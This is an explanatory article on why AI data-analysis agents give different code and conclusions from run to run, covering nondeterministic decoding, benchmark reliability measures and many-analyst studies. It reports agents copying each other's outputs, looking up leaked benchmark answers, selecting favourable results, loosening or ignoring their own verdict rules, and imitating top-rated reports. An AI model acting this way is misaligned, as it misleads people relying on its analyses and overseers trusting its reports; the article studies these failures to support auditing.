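# Run-to-run variability in analysis code written by AI agents, and how to audit the conclusions

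## What changes when an agent writes new code for every run

An AI agent for data analysis is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to do next without a person directing each step. A user gives it a dataset and a question in ordinary language, such as whether a training scheme raised wages, and gets back a written answer with numbers. With conventional reporting software, a programmer writes the procedure once and every user runs that same procedure, but an agent usually writes new code for every request. Two requests with the same wording and data can therefore lead to different programs, which can return different numbers or even opposite conclusions.

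This is a problem for whoever must decide whether to rely on the answer, such as a research lead, a journal editor or a regulator. They usually have only one program and one report to judge it by.

### What happens during a run

A run is one complete attempt at the question, from reading the data to stating a conclusion, with no memory of other attempts. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used a fairly typical setup in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Each agent received a hypothesis, the location of a data file and an estimand (the exact quantity to estimate). It had a Python session that kept its variables between steps, a command line and a file editor. It repeatedly wrote some code, ran it, read the output or error message, and decided what to do next. Within 250 messages and 60 minutes, it had to submit working code, a narrative report, a p-value for its main test and a verdict of "supported"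 or "not supported".

The agent works roughly as a human analyst would. It opens the file, looks at the columns, finds odd or missing values, builds the variables it needs, fits a statistical model and writes up the result, and nearly every step requires a choice. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand but let the agents decide how to clean the data and handle missing values, which other variables to adjust for, what shape of relationship to assume and which estimator to use. Many real requests leave the estimand open as well. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, give the example of asking whether a platform's strategy increases fairness, which could be measured with several different metrics.

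Gao and Xiao use the word "fork" for an analytical choice with two or more defensible options, and "specification" for one complete path through the forks. For example, an agent faces a fork when it can measure trading volume either in dollars or in number of shares. If it adds up the wrong column, however, it has made an error that a reviewer can correct. Ten forks with two options each give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, specifications, and each yields one estimate.

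The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". The idea covers analysts who run only one analysis and report it honestly. Bertran and colleagues, summarizing that literature, write that even one reported model implicitly represents a larger set of analyses that the analyst might have carried out. The idea applies even more strongly to an agent working in a loop, because the agent sees intermediate results before it makes its later choices.

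### Eight shops and one missing number

Suppose a retail chain gives four of its eight shops a new layout and asks an agent whether the new layout raised sales. The figures below, in thousands of euros, are invented. Shop D's till failed to report this month.

| Shop | Layout | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | new | 11 | 12 |
| B | new | 13 | 13 |
| C | new | 10 | 11 |
| D | new | 4 | missing |
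| E | old | 10 | 11 |
| F | old | 11 | 12 |
| G | old | 11 | 11 |
| H | old | 10 | 10 |

In one run the agent leaves shop D out. The three remaining new-layout shops average 12, the old-layout shops average 11, and the agent reports that new-layout shops sell 1 more. In another run the agent fills the gap with shop D's figure from last month. The new-layout average falls to 10, and the agent reports that new-layout shops sell 1 less.

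Both treatments are defensible. If the till failed for reasons unrelated to sales, leaving the shop out introduces no systematic bias. But shop D is plainly small, and leaving it out makes the new-layout group look bigger than it is. Filling in the 4 corrects this but assumes that sales in shop D did not change. The two programs could differ by a single line of Python. They return different answers, though each returns the same one every time it runs.

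A second fork makes things worse. The agent could compare the change since last month in place of this month's level, which is arguably a better reading of "raised". The two forks give four specifications:

| | Leave shop D out | Fill in last month's 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare this month's sales | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Compare the change since last month | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Eight shops are too few for any of these numbers to count as evidence, and in a large dataset a single missing value would rarely matter this much. But datasets with missing values usually have more than one, and how to handle them is only one of many choices that can differ between runs.

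### Three questions behind the word "reproducible"

The example of the shops involves three questions that people often confuse. The rerunning question is whether the same saved code gives the same number when someone executes it again on the same data, and for the shops it does. The regeneration question is whether the same request gives the same number when the agent writes new code, which for the shops depends on which options the agent happens to take. The method question is whether the conclusion holds if the analyst takes the other defensible options, and for the shops it does not.

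The existing terms for repeating an analysis do not help much here. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible when the same analysis steps on the same dataset consistently give the same answer, and robust when different workflows on the same dataset give a similar answer. The Association for Computing Machinery introduced definitions in 2013 that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable", and political scientists and economists use the two interchangeably. None of these definitions separately covers having an agent write the code again. An overseer who hears that an agent's result is reproducible needs to ask whether someone reran the same code or had the agent write new code.

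Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, tried to reproduce the reported results of papers from 62 journals. With the original data and code, they reproduced 75% of papers precisely and 88% at least approximately. When they had the data but had to write new code from the paper's description, the figures dropped to 43% and 73%. These analysts were humans trying to follow the original method, so most of them faced fewer open choices than an agent given only a question.

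The gap between rerunning code and regenerating it can be much wider for agents. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers in every case. With only a description of the methods, they exactly matched around 1% of the coefficients or fewer. Codex averaged 39% when it also had the model specification and the published results, but two of its five runs matched nearly every coefficient while others matched almost none.

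Much of the remaining gap came from choices that the original paper had not documented. For example, the 1996 survey used the code 999,996 for people who gave no answer about household income. An agent that misses the code will treat it as a very high income, and an agent that notices it must still decide whether to drop those people or estimate their incomes. This choice and three other undocumented choices about the sample changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000 per outcome. The agents reproduced the direction of the results far more reliably than the exact values. With only the methods description, they matched the published sign and significance in 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of cases. Once they also had the model specification, they matched in more than 91%.

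A model can write different code when it gets the same request again, and Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found differences even between executions with identical settings. Researchers who build studies on generated code have started to state which parts of their work can be reproduced. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) comes with a notice that its analysis of 320 saved model responses can be reproduced exactly, but that the responses cannot be regenerated bit for bit. The provider may also withdraw the model version that produced them.

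Regenerating the code is also no substitute for checking other methods. If the agent habitually drops incomplete rows, ten runs on the shop data might all report +1, and the answer would look stable even though −1 is just as defensible. Gao and Xiao worry that agents that all settled on one option would "replace a visible disagreement among analysts with an invisible sensitivity" to whatever option they share. Conversely, estimates can differ from run to run and still all support the same conclusion.

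### Human analysts disagreed first

Human analysts also reached different results from the same data before AI agents wrote analysis code. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 146,028 player–referee pairs and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams had to decide how to handle strict referees and whether to adjust for a player's position, league or club, and they chose 21 different combinations of covariates. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates, as odds ratios (where 1 means no difference), ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams disagreed less than the split suggests, since many of the confidence intervals overlapped and no team found a significant effect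 in the opposite direction.

Disagreement went further in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Across 1,253 models, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. The organisers then coded the teams' decisions, but these left more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results unexplained. The organisers attributed this to choices "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". That may be right, but their regressions could include only a few interactions between choices, so combinations they could not test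 could explain some of the remaining variance.

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an estimate varies when different researchers analyse the same sample, whereas a standard error measures how much it would vary across samples. The paper defines the nonstandard error as the interquartile range of the researchers' estimates, which is the width of the middle half. In its experiment, 164 finance teams studied 17 years of trading in a European stock index future. For the yearly trend in market efficiency (how closely prices resemble a random walk), the median estimate was −1.1% and the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5%, which for a normal distribution implies an interquartile range of 1.35 × 2.5, or about 3.4 points. On that question, estimates varied about twice as much between teams as sampling error would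 imply.

Expertise explained little of the spread in results in either the soccer or the immigration project, which is fairly good evidence against incompetence as the cause. Vague questions are a more likely cause, because teams that interpret a question differently will estimate different things. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance for this reason, but their agents still disagreed. Quality did matter somewhat in the finance project, where an increase of one standard deviation in a team's reproducibility score was associated with a 25% smaller nonstandard error. Code that reruns cleanly may therefore be a weak sign of a more conventional analysis.

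All three projects might have picked unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) addressed this concern by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which 457 analysts reanalysed 504 times. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. Only 34% of the effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original on the Cohen's d scale. The share of studies in which every analyst upheld the original claim was also 34%.

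If each claim had the same 74% chance of holding up in each of five independent reanalyses, all five analysts would agree with the original in about 22% of studies. The actual share was higher, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable method while others depend heavily on the analyst. Most of the studies had already undergone a reproduction attempt with the original specification, and the organisers excluded any that failed. A successful reproduction did not show which of the remaining claims would hold up under a different analysis.

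The manager of the retail chain is in the same position. She executes the program from the first run and gets +1.00, the same figure as in the report. A colleague reads the code line by line and finds no bug. Neither of them can tell from the file that on its next attempt the agent would have filled in the 4 and reported that the new layout loses sales.

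## What repeated runs on coding and agent benchmarks show

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. The model then computes new scores with that token added to the text. The two programs for the retail chain could have been identical up to the line that handles shop D, where one run picked a token that drops the row and the other picked one that fills it in.

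Most measurements of how often runs differ come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are convenient because a script can mark every attempt right or wrong.

### Sampling and temperature

By default, the software usually picks tokens partly at random. It turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly these favour the highest-scoring token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "drop" with a score of 2 and "fill" with a score of 1. At temperature T, the probability of "drop" is e<sup>2/T</sup> / (e<sup>2/T</sup> + e<sup>1/T</sup>). This is 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

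Each token depends on the ones before it. After "fill", the model writes code that looks up a value for shop D. The agent runs that code and adds the output to the text the model uses to compute its next scores. Two runs that differed by one token now continue from different results, and by the end they may have built different variables and fitted different statistical models.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

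Even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, a model can produce different text between runs because its token scores can change slightly. Computers round most fractions, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor splits into parts, and the split can depend on how much work the processor is doing at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal.

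A shared server groups requests from different users that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request may get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, offers it as an optional mode. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that such fixes slow the server down and do not work on all systems, and that two other popular serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM, did not offer them in the versions tested.

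Prefix caching also causes variation, and it matters most for agents. An agent resends its whole transcript to the server at every step, so the server saves its intermediate results for the earlier text and reuses them. In one evaluation that the paper cites, caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41 to 80%. But the server may have computed the saved results in pieces of a different size than it would use in a fresh computation, which probably changes the order in which numbers are added.

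To isolate this effect from other causes, *Same Request, Different Answer* used greedy decoding, a fixed random seed and a server that handled one request at a time. It ran 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns. With caching off, repeated runs matched in all 277,280 tokens, across ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. Temperature zero can therefore produce identical text if the operator controls the server closely enough.

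With caching on, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B departed from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks. That figure is for the version that stores the model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized versions, which store the weights in fewer bits to save memory. The share rose to 59.5% at eight bits and 82.5% at four bits, and was 77.1% at three. (The paper's first set of runs, which used a single task order, gave 36.2% at 16 bits and 75.0% at four.)

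Near ties between tokens were about equally common at 16 bits and at four bits, but caching shifted the gap between the top two scores more at four bits, by a median of 0.16 compared with 0.028 at 16 bits. Running the four-bit weights through the 16-bit arithmetic reduced the share of tasks that diverged from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the increase in divergence therefore came from how llama.cpp computes with quantized weights, and other serving programs may behave differently.

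At few positions in a text are the top two scores close enough for effects like caching to change the token. In the four-bit model, caching changed 19 of the 42 tokens where the scores were within 0.1 of each other, 4 of the 629 where the gap was between 1 and 3, and none of the 8,038 where it was larger than 3. But a long task has many positions, and one changed token can alter the rest of the run. The first difference typically appeared within the first few of about ten requests per task, so it could affect most of the task.

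Even two runs with caching on can differ from each other. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a store of past conversations, whose contents depend on what the server has already processed. With that store on, 31 of 80 tasks changed when the researchers repeated them, compared with one when it was off. When they restored the cache to the same state before each run, all the variation disappeared. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on the state of the cache, which the user doesn't send or see.

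An operator can turn caching off or use batch-invariant computation, but someone who uses a model over the internet generally cannot choose how the provider runs it. Anyone who only needs to reproduce a number can save the code and rerun it without the model. Making the model deterministic would not remove the underlying choice between analyses. If "drop" scores 2.01 and "fill" scores 2.00, a deterministic server will drop the row every time, but a slightly reworded request might make every run choose "fill" instead.

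Runs that produce different text often reach the same answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* also gave the four-bit model 500 school mathematics problems. The cached and uncached texts differed on 45.4% of them, but only 12 problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse, with 459 correct with caching and 453 without. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that caching changed the text on 34 to 47% of mathematics problems, with little change in average accuracy. A model can reach the one right answer to a school mathematics problem in many ways, but in a data analysis, a different method may lead to a different but equally defensible number.

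### Five programs for each of 829 problems

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of this kind of variation in generated code, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They sent GPT-3.5 the same request five times for each of 829 programming problems. The problems came from CodeContests and APPS, which include competition problems, and HumanEval, which consists of short hand-written exercises. They ran all five programs for each problem on the benchmark's tests and compared the outputs with one another, whether or not they were correct.

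On many problems, there was not a single test on which all five programs gave the same output:

| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 (default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

One program that always gives a different output from the other four is enough to put a problem in the table, so these figures do not mean that all five programs behaved differently from one another. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the programs two at a time at the default temperature, an average of 27% of test outputs matched on CodeContests, 47% on APPS and 67% on HumanEval. The paper's introduction reports the share of problems as above 50% on all three benchmarks, but this is true only of a variant of the measure that leaves out tests ending in an error.

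The variation still affected correctness. On 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test while another failed every test, so a user who asked only once could have received either. The share was smaller on APPS (10.40%) and CodeContests (3.64%), partly because GPT-3.5 often failed those problems all five times.

Ouyang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to zero made the programs more alike but left the average share of passed tests almost unchanged. On CodeContests at temperature zero, five programs generated within a single request were practically identical, but when the programs came from five separate requests, all five agreed on only 37% of test outputs on average. This would be expected if the remaining variation came from server conditions, which can change between requests. Ouyang and colleagues left the cause open, though,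 and mentioned the model's internal design as another possibility.

The wording of the request also affected agreement. At temperature zero on CodeContests, asking the model to reason step by step before writing the code lowered the average agreement among all five programs from 37% to 28%, possibly because longer text contains more near ties. Asking for concise code raised it slightly, to 39%. If text length is the reason, agents are especially prone to this variability, since they may write many pages of reasoning and code before they reach a conclusion.

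GPT-4 varied less than GPT-3.5 at the default temperature. On CodeContests, the share of problems where no test gave the same output in every run was 75.76% for GPT-3.5 and 46.06% for GPT-4. At temperature zero the two models were nearly level, at 41.21% and 43.64%. Lowering the temperature hardly affected GPT-4, which is strange because it should have removed the random sampling. Both models are now old, and neither worked as an agent in this study, so the figures are weak evidence of how much today's agents vary.

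### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Later research on agents often uses two measures with confusingly similar names. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define pass@k as success in at least one of k attempts and pass^k as success in all k of them. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>
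- pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 99.97%, and a pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. Which measure matters depends on how the output is used. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five programs and keep one that passes, so pass@5 is a fair guide. A company that acts on every answer without checking it should care about pass^5.

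The calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance of solving each task. Suppose instead that it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is still 80%, and its pass@5 and pass^5 are also 80%. This agent would be much easier to oversee, because people could learn which tasks not to give it. Neither average accuracy nor a single run of each task can distinguish the two agents.

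Some recent models still have a low pass^5. The data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and the best open-weight model solved 33%. Toloka chose the tasks itself, so the figures might be quite different for other office work.

### Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy

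Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two agent benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. The team used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agents attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero except on the reasoning models, which did not offer that setting.

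The team measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at each task by computing (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its published scores for this measure are too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, has the corrected scores.

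The dashboard now covers 15 agents, including some based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, though all three companies have since released newer models. It reports that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly, and that consistency was one of the areas with little progress. The scores on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google are a good illustration:

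| Models compared | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.75 → 0.78 |

The consistency score in this table gives equal weight to three parts: the measure of success and failure, how similar the agent's actions are between runs, and how much its costs and running time vary. These parts can move in opposite directions. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the success-and-failure part rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the similarity in the order of their actions fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The combined score therefore understates the progress for someone who cares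 only about final answers.

The high success-and-failure scores also show that agents are very different from the 80% agent with the same chance of success on every task. With five attempts per task, that agent would score about 0.49 on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had 79.2% accuracy on GAIA, scored 0.84. It must therefore have solved many tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, so its pass^5 is probably well above the 80% agent's 33%.

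Not every newer model fits this pattern. GPT-5.5 has a combined consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents may behave more consistently on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured. Open-ended questions about a dataset resemble GAIA's tasks more closely in this respect, so a good consistency score on structured tasks may not carry over to data analysis.

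Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes less so. The team attributes this to larger models being able to solve a task in more ways, but did not test that directly. If the explanation is right, a more capable agent might also find a larger number of defensible ways to analyse a dataset, so its runs might differ more.

### Most analysis questions have no answer key

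All of these scores depend on an answer key, and even benchmark designers find it hard to write a correct one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The Princeton team later found that its agents could look up the correct GAIA answers during the test, in a file stored with the task or on public websites, and it blocked both routes. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to give the same one each time, so the leaks could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy.

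A consistency score also cannot replace the answer key, because an agent that nearly always fails can score as highly as a more accurate one. The least accurate agent in the GAIA table got 12.9% of answers right, yet its success-and-failure score was 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

The manager of the retail chain has no answer key. Suppose she runs the agent five times and gets +1.00 four times and −1.00 once. She cannot compute pass@5 or pass^5, because both require knowing which answer is right. The Princeton formula gives a consistency of 0.36 whichever of the two answers she treats as right.

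## How far the answers differ when agents repeat a data analysis

In four studies from 2026, language models repeated a whole data analysis many times, on questions with no answer key. Two studies reused questions on which human teams had disagreed. Alizadeh and colleagues used the immigration question, and Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, used the finance project's six questions about a European stock index future. Gao and Xiao asked similar questions about an American stock fund. Cui and Alexander, in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, chose a task a manager might give a junior analyst.

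| Study | Subject | Runs | Could the model revise its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* | Reappointments to public bodies | 480 attempts with six models | No |
| Gao and Xiao | Trading in a US stock fund | 150 with Claude Code | Yes |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Immigration and support for social policy | 20 with Claude Code, 20 with Codex | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Trading in a European index future | 158 with GPT-5.2 | Only if the code failed or left out results |

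The last column matters because a model that can revise its work can correct mistakes, but it also has more choices to make.

### Small differences in preparing the data

Cui and Alexander used records of 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Their request described five steps: combine 12 yearly files, mark the reappointments, compute each organisation's reappointment rate for each year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart. They tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at four temperatures. The models wrote a single script in half of the attempts and a separate script for each step in the other half. They ran each combination of model, temperature and script format ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

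The regression slopes differed in both sign and size, and fell into clusters. Attempts with identical settings could differ even at temperature zero. Since the request spelled out the regression, most of this variation must have come from earlier steps. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Others broke ties differently when they sorted the records, and so counted a different record as a person's first appointment. About 1.5% of the records named no organisation, and keeping or dropping them changed the regression sample.

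For most attempts, these differences did not affect the conclusion. The t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) was usually near zero, showing no clear relationship, and a human analyst who did the same task found none either. With separate scripts, no attempt had a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a few of the single-script attempts could have led someone who ran only one of them to claim a significant relationship that almost no other attempt showed.

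The study probably overstates how much a current agent would vary on this task, because the models wrote their code in one shot, without seeing what happened when it ran. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt that used one script but none that used separate scripts, because it mishandled a file path in the second step. An agent would have seen the error message and could have fixed the path. Cui and Alexander also had to turn off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to set its temperature. They did not separate mistakes, such as leaving out a year of data, from choices that might be reasonable, such as either treatment of the records without an organisation.

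### One fork can split the answers in two

Gao and Xiao tested real agents on a much larger dataset. They ran 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, on about 7 billion rows of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent worked in a sealed container because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied each other's outputs. The whole pilot, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human project it imitated took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

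Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six quantities from 2015 to 2024. Three of these are the quoted spread (the gap between the best available buying and selling prices), the realized spread (an estimate of what the traders who post those prices earn), and price impact (how far a trade moves the price). The table gives the interquartile range (IQR) across agents and the fork that explains the most variance.

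| Trend in | Median (% a year) | IQR (points) | Most important fork | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realized spread | +4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
| Volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
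| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

If each agent had analyzed a fresh sample, sampling error alone would give the estimates an IQR of about 1.35 standard errors. The agents all had the same data, yet the IQR was more than 3 times the typical agent's standard error on four of the six questions, including one where it was 15 times as large.

Volume is the clearest case. Agents that measured it in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade, so investors could trade fewer shares for more money. Agents that chose the same measure hardly differed, with an IQR of at most 0.25 points. The user could have prevented nearly all of the disagreement by specifying whether to measure volume in dollars or shares.

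The volume figures also show that the IQR can miss a disagreement when fewer than a quarter of the agents differ from the rest. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, so the lower quartile fell in their group and the upper quartile fell in the group that used dollars. The IQR of 10.69 is the distance between the two groups. If only 30 agents had counted shares, both quartiles would have fallen in the dollar group and the IQR would have been close to zero, even though a fifth of the agents would still have reported a fall. The retail manager's five runs, four at +1.00 and one at −1.00, have an IQR of zero.

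For market efficiency, the sign of the median trend depended on a choice that looks purely technical, whether to take the absolute value of the autocorrelation (the correlation between one return and the next). Among the agents that used autocorrelation, those that took absolute values found a median trend of +1.6% a year, while those that used signed values found −0.6%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if autocorrelation goes from −0.02 to −0.04, the signed value falls but the absolute value rises. In an efficient market, past returns do not help to predict the next one, so autocorrelation should be close to zero. The absolute value seems the better choice because predictability in either direction means a less efficient market, but Gao and Xiao treat both as valid.

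A fork that explains most of the variance is not always important. The choice between logarithms and plain values explains 88% of the variance in estimates of the quoted spread, but nearly all of those estimates were close to −6% anyway. For volatility, it explains only 21% of the variance, yet agents that chose the same option had an IQR of at most 0.12 points, compared with 0.54 across all agents. A few extreme estimates probably account for much of the remaining variance, since they affect the variance far more than the IQR.

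### Review changed the analyses and examples made them alike

In the second stage of the pilot, each agent revised its work after receiving written reviews from AI reviewers. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the IQR stayed almost the same on every question. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

In the third stage, every agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same measure, the IQR fell by 80 to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top-rated reports, the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short periods. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for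 one measure, most of the switches should have been to that measure. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents mostly imitated what they saw, and suspect that this is because language models tend to go along with whatever a user presents.

The finance project's four stages did bring human teams closer together, cutting the IQR of their estimates by 47%, according to O'Donovan (2026), *AI "Errors"*, a set of slides discussing the paper of that name. But the pilot copied its stages from that project, so the human teams also saw top-rated papers, and imitation could account for part of their convergence too. The pilot tried only one round of AI review with simple instructions, and a better-designed review might have a larger effect.

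Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence. If five agents all copy one report, their agreement adds little to the report itself.

### Similar estimates and different verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs, each with a written plan, an analysis and a conclusion. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run. Codex averaged 18, though three of its runs fitted only two models. A random sample of 20 human teams averaged about 16.

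The table shows what share of the estimates were statistically significant, with equal weight for each run or team. Negative estimates support the hypothesis.

| | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

Codex's results look much like those of the human teams, while Claude Code found far fewer positive effects. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the full distributions of estimates for each survey question. For attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences, they could not distinguish either agent's estimates from the human ones. Both agents' estimates differed from the human ones on a composite scale that combines several questions, perhaps because the agents built it from a more uniform set. The agents could search the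 web freely and the human results were already public, so the similarity would be less impressive if any runs found them.

In two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs, the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Of the 190 possible pairs of Claude Code runs, 2 × 18 = 36 contain opposite conclusions, so someone who ran Claude Code twice would have had about a 19% chance of getting different answers. For Codex, the chance was 27%.

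Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. First, they told the agents to act as social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This barely affected the average estimate. The number of supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be chance. Second, they told the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two with the original prompt, while Codex supported it in five, up from three.

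Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from about 19% under the neutral prompt to 26%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Claude Code hardly needed new estimates to follow the instruction, because an average neutral-prompt run, with 53 models, already contained around ten results that fitted the hypothesis.

A verdict rule specifies in advance which estimates would count as support, for example at least four significantly negative estimates out of six. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to the absence of such rules. Eleven of the 20 Claude Code plans included a rule under the neutral prompt, compared with eight of 20 under the instruction to select. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule under that instruction found support.

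Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 found support, so even if all 12 runs without a rule did, at least six of the eight with a rule must have too. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten, so some runs may have written a rule and then ignored it. In three other runs the agent loosened its criterion, once counting a p-value of 0.10 in favour of the hypothesis.

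This experiment shows that an overseer who compares only the estimates from different runs can miss a change that reverses nearly every conclusion. It does not establish how often an agent would pick favourable results without being told to.

### Exact numbers need the original code

In the reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues, both agents matched every published coefficient only when they had the original code. Without it, Codex runs given identical materials ranged from matching nearly all the coefficients to matching almost none. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the paper, reports that one run fell in between, with 72% of the odds ratios correct.

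A plausible reason is that some runs worked out how Stata, the statistics program used for the original study, estimates and rounds its results, while others wrote internally consistent Python code that gave a different third decimal. A run of the second kind fails a test of exact agreement, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a policymaker. The published table also misprints one significance marker, so even an agent that gets all the numbers right will disagree with it there.

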